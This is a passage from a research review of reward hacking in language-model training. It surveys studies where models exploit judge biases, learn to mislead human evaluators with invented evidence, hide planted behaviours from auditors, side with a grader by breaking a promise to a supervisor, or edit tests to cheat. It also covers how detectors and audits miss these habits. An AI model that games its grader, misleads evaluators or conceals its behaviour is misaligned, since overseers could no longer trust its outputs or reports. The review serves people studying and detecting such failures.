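The reward in that replication was a count of biases, with no attempt to measure quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept a realistic reward and added one bias to it. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as judge and scores each answer against written criteria. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a second judge that looks for a single feature:

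biased score = clean score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the biased score, and the researchers track the clean score separately. They set α to 0.5, a large bonus considering that they counted a clean score above 0.5 as success on the task.

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. The scoring in each run was biased towards specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed structure. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring answers with the favoured feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most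 frequent result as the onset and reported the range.

| Dataset | Feature the judge favours | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
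| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the same odds for an unsuccessful one. Within each dataset, exploitation began later when the ratio was lower. The earlier formula for a feature's growth, q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀), predicts this. The bonus contributes 0.5 to the gap R₁ − R₀ in every run, and the clean score contributes the rest. Answers with self-praise tended to be worse, which made their total advantage smaller than 0.5. The factor q(1 − q) also fits the two runs without exploitation, blessing phrases on VerInstruct and fixed structure on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced those features. If q is close to zero, even a large bonus produces little growth.

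Because the onsets are known, CHERRL can score detectors that read training logs. The detectors were given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The most accurate detector was an agent that compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis and tests it with code. It missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the run with the fixed structure, where the reference range spans 142 steps. A general coding agent built on the same language model missed by 33 steps. Monitors that examined samples from 16 fixed steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs. All six runs contained a bias that the policy exploited, so these scores don't measure how often the detectors raise false alarms.

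A detector can correctly identify when a proxy emerged but misidentify the proxy itself. In the VerInstruct run with a bias towards specific words, the answers came to use "empower" heavily. One coding agent placed the onset at step 150, well within the reference range, but attributed the change to length. A developer who penalised long answers on the basis of that diagnosis would have left the bonus for "empower" in place.

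### A keyword that independent reward models did not favour

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, planted a proxy in the policy's own writing. They trained a Qwen model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor answer that did not, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst of each four became a preference pair. In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

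A reward model trained on these pairs learned the proxy. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. The average difference in score (the bias strength) was 0.61. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then tried four reward models that other researchers had trained on different data. In the matched pairs, all four tended to score the version without "AI" higher. Yet when each model picked the best of several responses from the policy, the share of picked responses containing "AI" still rose with the number of responses to choose from. The word appeared in the policy's good answers but not its poor ones, so picking good answers also favored those with the word.

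Bias strength and the gap R₁ − R₀ have opposite signs here. If the word lowers an answer's reward by 0.3 and the good answers otherwise score 2.0 higher, the bias strength is −0.3 and the gap is 1.7. Training and selection respond to the gap. An audit with counterfactual pairs would have correctly cleared all four reward models, but selection would still have spread the habit. Comparing rewards between the policy's actual outputs that contain the word and those that don't, as OpenAI did for "goblin", would have revealed the problem.

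The planted link was very strong. In a version without the trigger phrase, 45.4% of single responses contained "AI", as did 65.0% of the winners when a reward model picked the better of two. Let w be the chance that a response with the word beats one without it. Then

0.454² + 2 × 0.454 × 0.546 × w = 0.65,

which gives a w of about 0.90. Weaker links also had an effect. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, their share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with the best of 16, and when they were no better, it did not rise. In another test, only 5% of the preference pairs had the planted pattern and the rest were ordinary. Selection then amplified the word about as much as it had with the original data.

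The researchers also proposed a detector that works without a suspected word. It samples 512 responses to a prompt and checks whether high-reward and low-reward responses form separate clusters in a language model's activations. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the planted policy and two for an ordinary one, and "can you" was the most common word pair in the flagged prompts. However, its false positive rate for identifying the prompts with the trigger was 56%. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a link between quality and an unwanted habit arises in ordinary training.

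### Do planted proxies resemble natural ones?

A detection rate on planted proxies is useful only if natural proxies are about as hard to find. *AuditBench* shows how much the method of planting matters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a few of which are close to surface proxies, such as flattery and a tone that grows peppier during a conversation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to disclose its behaviour, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total. An AI investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

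The investigator's average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The best tool generated many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group, whose models had trained on documents. On the hardest group, which had trained on conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text continuation probably works well on the first group because its format resembles that of the training documents. A policy that learns to use the word "goblin" from a reward has not trained on thousands of documents describing that habit.

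Planted models can have other giveaways. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking a model about its "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to uncover a planted fact, because of quirks in the documents used to plant it. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models that showed the same planted behaviour equally strongly but had learned it through different training methods. A tool that describes activations in words performed much better on some than on others, so models that show a behaviour equally strongly are not necessarily equally good tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a valid test model should also remain about as capable as the model it came from. Its survey of earlier work lists the study by Marks and colleagues as measuring only how often the target behaviour occurred.

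Overt habits depend less on such details. The AuditBench investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through ordinary conversation, since both appear in many responses. But it sometimes misidentified a visible habit. For example, it mistook the increasingly peppy model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy, even though summaries of the conversations described the enthusiasm directly.

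Researchers can also test tools on natural behaviours, using experiments to establish the right answers. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviours in ordinary transcripts and edit the prompts to see what caused them. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counted as true if the frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims, either from the transcript alone or with the help of one of three tools that read the model's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none improved these judgements.

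This is the most direct evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but other explanations are possible. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a hidden behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues note that most of their natural behaviours were fairly simple. Their method also checks one claim at a time, so it can measure how often a tool is right about a known behaviour but not how many behaviours it misses.

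Natural proxies that developers have already traced could also serve as tests. For example, OpenAI could run other detection methods on the training outputs from its Nerdy personality and see which methods pick out the creature words. A collection of such cases would still over-represent habits that are easy to notice, since developers have to notice a habit before they can trace it.

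## Proxies that the judge shares or that have no fixed form

Developers are unlikely to investigate a habit that they like. Tests that compare a reward model with a judge have a similar weakness, because they reveal only the cases where the two disagree. For example, the search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy could detect a preference for invented details only because its judge usually preferred answers without them. Suppose that adding a made-up statistic makes the answer worse in all of 100 pairs, but the judge prefers the answer with the statistic in 60 of them. The search would not count this preference as a bias, and a reward model that shared it would seem to be working well.

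Reward models and judges often make the same errors. A reward model learns from human choices, so it can pick up whatever misleads people, and an AI judge may have learned from similar data.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback training can lead a model to mislead people and not just a reward model. It used two tasks in which correctness did not depend on the experiment's evaluators. In one, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

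The training rewards measured correctness less strictly. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of such arguments and the other on general votes from the public site Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with only a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for passing the full set of tests. Passing simple tests was therefore a proxy that the reward and the human judges shared.

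The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students who could program to judge programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

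| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. Less effort does not explain the result, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

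After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Wen and colleagues did not edit these features one at a time, so it is uncertain which ones misled people.

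They also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

Wen and colleagues adapted a probing method that had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on their own model's programs.

### A challenge to the training setup

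In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the setup may have caused much of this effect. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. These models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

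The language model saw little of the passage either, because the code cut the text from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with roughly the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

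They then reran the version with the general reward model, this time using a newer Llama model, prompting it to reason step by step, and giving both the language model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. This suggests that a model with enough information can earn more reward by being right, at least on this task.

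It is less clear which change mattered. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They conclude that reward hacking had disappeared, because they define it as reward going up while accuracy goes down. But Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, which could also happen if reward rises while accuracy stays near chance. Settling this would require a new test with people, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one.

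The programming result has similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits. The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators also lack the time to check everything.

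The human error rates are still valid measurements of how those models affected people. They show that a reward model and hurried readers can both favor answers based on evidence they haven't checked. The reward model did not have the passage, and the readers had it for only three minutes, although reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15. But the study is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes a language model misleading when the reward model has the information it needs.

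### Style in public rankings

Public rankings also depend on human judges. On Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. The site then ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Movva and colleagues found that these votes tend to favour headings, lists and bold text, so a model could climb the ranking by formatting its answers more heavily.

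Controlling for style means adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γd),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in a style feature such as length, and γ is its fitted weight. With several features, each has its own d and γ. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Suppose model A beats model B in 57% of votes, a difference of 0.28 in log odds. If A's longer answers account for 0.20 of that, the remaining 0.08 corresponds to a win rate of 52%. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, A's lead shrinks from 49 points to 14.

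In August 2024, Arena introduced a ranking that controlled for length, headers, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest weight. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Style had evidently influenced voters enough to change the order of leading models.

But the voters may still have been right. Someone who asks how to fix a bicycle may prefer numbered steps because they are easier to follow, and a longer answer may include a step the shorter one omits. The weight γ also covers useful content that tends to come with length, so controlling for length can remove credit that a model deserves. If half of the 0.20 in the example reflects useful content, A's fair lead is about 31 points rather than 14.

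One way to tell a real preference from a mistake is to ask whether the person would keep it after learning more about the answers. A reader who likes lists will probably still like them after checking that both answers are correct, but one who chose an answer for its precise statistics would probably reject it on learning that they were invented. A vote taken after a minute's reading cannot distinguish between these cases. Even a real preference may not be universal. A minority of raters in one of Movva's datasets preferred paragraphs to lists, so a reward for lists would suit most users but give the rest a format they like less.

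### Standards outside the judge

Finding a proxy that misleads both the reward model and the judge requires a standard that the proxy cannot easily influence. Checkable answers are the simplest such standard. A researcher can compare how often the judge accepts known wrong answers with and without the feature. If it accepts wrong answers more often when they cite a statistic, statistics may be misleading it. Adding statistics to other wrong answers would test whether they are the cause. BiasScope similarly tested its biases on pairs with objectively correct answers.

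Small effects take a lot of data to detect. With 100 wrong answers of each kind, a rise in acceptance from 41% to 65% would be obvious. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, a test would need about 1,600 of each kind. A check also has to be thorough. Being checkable isn't enough, since the two simplest tests for each program were checkable too.

Many valuable answers, such as career advice or a summary of a legal dispute, have no answer key. Experts with enough time can check citations and notice omissions that a hurried rater would miss. But they may also prefer confident or polished prose, and they are too expensive to judge more than a small sample. It would make sense to give them the answers that the reward model and the usual judge both rate highly, because comparing the two ratings would not reveal a problem with those answers.

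Later outcomes can help in judging an answer when even experts are unsure. A developer could check whether a program still worked a month later, or whether following a repair guide fixed the bicycle. This evidence arrives slowly and depends on many things besides the answer. User satisfaction is a poor substitute. Chandna and colleagues criticise the experiment but accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

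### Features that change with the grader

The methods so far look for a feature that a model favours consistently. A model may instead produce whatever it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will score highly. If it believes the grader gives short answers higher scores, it writes short answers, and its style changes when that belief changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and measures how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

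In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A model from late in a training run chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Adding "even numbers" to a list of proxies would not help, because the model would presumably have given an odd number if the grader had rewarded odd numbers. In a related case, the audited model with 52 invented biases exploited five biases that it had learned about only from documents.

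Removing one feature at a time may not help either. If a developer starts to penalise bold text, a reward-seeking model that learns the new rule will stop using bold and look for another feature that the grader rewards. The count of bold markers will then fall to zero, although the tendency that produced them is unchanged.

Some models mention the grader in their written reasoning, but this is an unreliable guide to reward-seeking because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two models from that training run mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also indicates that penalising visible signs of shortcuts in a model's reasoning can make the signs rarer without reducing the shortcuts.

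### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that described what the grader rewards. The documents did not show AI models acting on this information, so the model could not copy the behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

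Changing only the belief about the grader is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers saw this in early experiments. They therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wants feature f and the other party wants its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the two copies produce the feature at rates R₁ and R₂, the measure is

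Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂),

where logit(R) is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

Most of the experiments used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. This makes the result easier to interpret, because a difference in quality can't explain why a model switches from one to the other.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the intended party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

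They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the two copies of the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b differed by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the difference was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so training them to cheat apparently also made them more responsive to graders in general.

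### The trend across a training run

The main experiment followed four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Preferences changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. If later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better, those preferences should have grown stronger too.

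The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks. The researchers don't know why. On those longer tasks, the models may have catered to the grader less or recalled the documents less often.

The study also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's rates.

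| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Average | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 32% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 48% | 4.2 |

An ordinary audit that mixed the two conditions equally would find broken promises in 32% of cases at the early checkpoint and 48% at the late one. It would show that the behaviour had become more common, but not that it had come to depend almost entirely on what the model believed about the grader. The gap between the conditions was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second test, which put a model under pressure to falsify reports.

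The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion. It may already have assumed that the grader rewarded only finished tasks, a reasonable guess after many coding exercises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

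Fine-tuning on documents may change more than the intended belief, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. They also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model could mean the model had not absorbed the belief. The upward trend comes from a single training run.

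The method also requires permission to fine-tune the model, which most outside researchers do not have for leading commercial systems. A developer who gets a positive result learns that the model will adapt to a grader, but still has to find out what the model currently predicts the grader will reward.

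## What tests on a fixed set of responses cannot establish

A developer who finds a proxy usually corrects the reward model so that it stops rewarding the feature, and then has to check that the correction worked. Most checks use an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses that the reward model scores before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues argue that no result on such a set can guarantee a better policy, because the policy trained on the corrected reward will write different responses from those in the set.

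### Why a corrected reward passes its own audit

Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's reliance on a feature with a regression on the audit set. Write φ₁, …, φ_K for the features, such as length and stated confidence, and r for the reward. The reliance is the list of coefficients g₁, …, g_K for which

g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K

comes closest to r, meaning that the average squared error is as small as possible. A correction aimed at feature i subtracts its term:

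r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

Take an audit set of four responses, with each feature coded as +1 or −1:

| Response | Length | Confidence | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, confident | +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| Long, hedged | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Short, confident | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Short, hedged | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The best fit to the original rewards has a coefficient of 2 for length and 1 for confidence, so the correction subtracts twice the length. A new regression on the corrected rewards gives 0 for length and still 1 for confidence. With any data, the length coefficient would fall to 0 and the other coefficients would stay the same, because the residuals of the first regression have no linear relationship with any of the features and the subtraction does not change them. Testing the corrected reward for dependence on length in the audit set therefore only repeats the arithmetic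 that produced the correction. The published length correction that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested passed in this way. It nearly removed the pooled correlation with length but often strengthened the correlation within prompts.

The coefficient also depends on which responses are in the audit set. In one of their simulations, the reward rises with both length and the square of length. With an audit set of average length, the coefficient is 1.0, and the correction lowers true quality. With an audit set 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the coefficient is −1.4, so the correction adds a bonus for length, and true quality rises. The reward model and the starting policy are the same in both cases.

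### What can happen once a policy trains on the corrected reward

To judge a correction by its effect on training, one has to compare two policies that start from the same model and use the same β. One trains on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by the change in average true quality and by whether the average of any other spurious feature changes:

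| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | successful correction | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | over-correction | harmful substitution |

Over-correction can happen when the correction is too strong or when the feature was partly useful. For example, a length penalty can remove explanations as well as padding. A correction has no effect if the policy hardly exploited the feature. Bias substitution, which gives the paper its name, is the shift from one proxy to another. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers and to confident ones, a policy that can no longer gain from length may still gain from confidence.

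The categories describe what changed but don't identify what caused the change in quality. If a correction lowers quality by removing useful text and also happens to alter the number of exclamation marks, it counts as harmful substitution even if the change in exclamation marks did no harm.

### Four starting policies with the same audit

The impossibility theorem covers any statistic S that a researcher could compute from the audit set using the features, the original and corrected rewards, and even the true quality of every response. Ranking accuracy, win rates between audit responses, accuracy adjusted for style and the regression coefficients above are all examples. For any β greater than zero, there are an audit set, a reward, a correction and four starting policies p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ such that

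S(p₁) = S(p₂) = S(p₃) = S(p₄) for every such S,

although training on the corrected reward leads to a successful correction from p₁, a contaminated success from p₂, harmful substitution from p₃ and over-correction from p₄.

The proof needs only two surface features, length and confidence, along with true quality. Let the reward be their sum:

r = length + confidence + quality.

In the audit set the three are uncorrelated and have the same spread, so the regression gives each a coefficient of 1, and removing length leaves

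r′ = confidence + quality.

Now suppose that in the starting policy's responses each of the three follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a normal distribution, the factor exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimal policy only moves the averages. A reward of 1 per unit of length raises average length by 1/β, and it moves anything correlated with length by that correlation times 1/β. Removing the reward for length reverses these movements, so the correction changes the averages by

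−ρ_c/β for confidence and −ρ_q/β for quality,

where ρ_c and ρ_q are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting policy's responses. With β at 1, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| Policy | ρ_c | ρ_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | successful correction |
| p₂ | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
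| p₃ | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | harmful substitution |
| p₄ | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | over-correction |

Policy p₃, for example, tends to hedge in its longer answers, which are also slightly better. Rewarding length had kept its confidence lower and its quality higher than they would otherwise have been, and the correction removes both effects. The audit doesn't use the starting policy, so it gives the same results for all four policies.

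This example reverses one sign in the paper's construction, where ρ_c is +0.5 for p₂ and p₃. Confidence then falls by 0.5 along with length. Lamparth and colleagues' definition still counts this as substitution, because it includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. A developer would hardly say that a policy had moved to a new proxy when it had become less overconfident, so the direction of a change matters too.

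Knowing the true quality of the audit responses does not help predict the outcome of training, which depends on how length correlates with quality and confidence in the starting policy's own responses. In this simple model, a developer could make the prediction before any training by sampling responses from the starting policy and checking whether the longer ones are better and whether they are more hedged. Real rewards and policies are less regular, but the check takes little effort.

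The theorem also does not apply when the audit responses come from the starting policy itself and the developer knows β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the developer can then weight each response by exp(r/β), normalised for each prompt, to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces. If rewards follow a normal distribution and training raises their average by m standard deviations, a standard calculation shows that n weighted responses are equivalent to only about n × exp(−m²) ordinary ones. For 10,000 weighted responses, the equivalent number is about 3,700 when m is 1, 180 when m is 2, and one when m is 3.

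A correction can change the spread of the rewards even when it leaves most rankings unchanged. Suppose the reward has coefficients of 1 for confidence, 1 for quality and 0.5 for length, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing length then raises the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had been offsetting the other two. The larger spread has the same effect as making β about 21% smaller, so the policy will move further from its starting point. A developer who sees the policy become more confident can't tell whether the correction shifted the pressure to confidence or increased all the pressures together. Rescaling the corrected reward to the original spread would distinguish the two explanations.

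### What would be sufficient

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a test can identify the outcome correctly if it includes the responses of both trained policies, one for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and average features, and both can be calculated from those responses.

Most of the difficulty is that the researcher must already have a list of the spurious features to track and a measure of true quality that does not share the reward model's errors. A test of length, confidence and flattery can establish at most that those three features did not change, so it cannot rule out a shift to triple spaces.

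Rewards and features must also be bounded on the starting policy's responses, no feature may duplicate a combination of the others, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Language often breaks this last condition, since a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. The classification also uses only averages. If a correction makes a policy more confident about medicine and equally less confident about history, average confidence stays the same and the test detects no change.

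### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in actual training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, in this case four, and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The reward was

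R(y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

where R is the reward model's score and λ is 0, 4 or 8. Each value of λ had four runs with different random seeds, for 12 runs in total. Each run lasted 600 steps with β at 0.02.

The researchers measured length on new UltraFeedback prompts. They measured accuracy and confidence on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which have no answer options. The model answered each question and stated the probability that the answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answer with the correct one. The "discrimination" row gives the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart.

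| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training on the reward model without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, held steady throughout, so a developer who had checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked. The results of a flattery test, which counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected, showed no clear trend.

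The penalty clearly harmed the model, but the evidence that it did so by shifting pressure to confidence is weaker. Average stated confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.24 at λ = 0 and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging, so the penalty pushes the policy towards confidence. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model penalises hedging, but nobody measured whether it gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident responses. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a suitable test, comparing answers to the same prompt to check whether stated confidence predicts reward after controlling for length.

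The penalty may also have lowered accuracy directly, as has happened in work on training models to reason more briefly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes performance worse, and *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model to solve the problem. This explanation fits mathematics better than trivia, where an answer takes only a few words. More refusals could also have lowered accuracy, but the researchers did not count refusals. Reading a few hundred of the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

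The size of the harm is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests the four runs differed a lot. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were not clearly distinguishable from chance. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

These policies were also far from the optimum that both theorems assume. At λ = 8, each token saved adds 0.08 to the reward. Under the formula for the optimal policy, each token saved multiplies a response's odds by exp(0.08/0.02), or about 55, other rewards being equal, but the runs shortened the average response by only 34 tokens. The experiment supports the theorem's practical point, that a correction can succeed on its target and still do harm, but it doesn't test the theorem's exact predictions.

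In related work, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other models with the same kind of length penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. In image recognition, Li and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one shortcut made it rely more on another. The image result is clearer evidence because the researchers had labelled both shortcuts in the test images.

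### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training to see whether those works had checked for such shifts. None reported how both true quality and a stated list of other spurious features changed in the policy's responses.

In five of the 30, quality fell in at least one setting. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation, and at one setting of β the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the lengths in the training data, and the resulting policy lost to the uncorrected one in 45% of comparisons and won 25%. The evidence for two of the five comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. One of these tests was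 of the probe removal that Lamparth and Fein had developed, which improved selection with four reward models and made it worse with the fifth.

When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data, the results depended on the setting. The policy trained on balanced Stack Exchange data beat the ordinary policy 57% of the time, but the one trained on balanced synthetic pairs beat it only 44% of the time.

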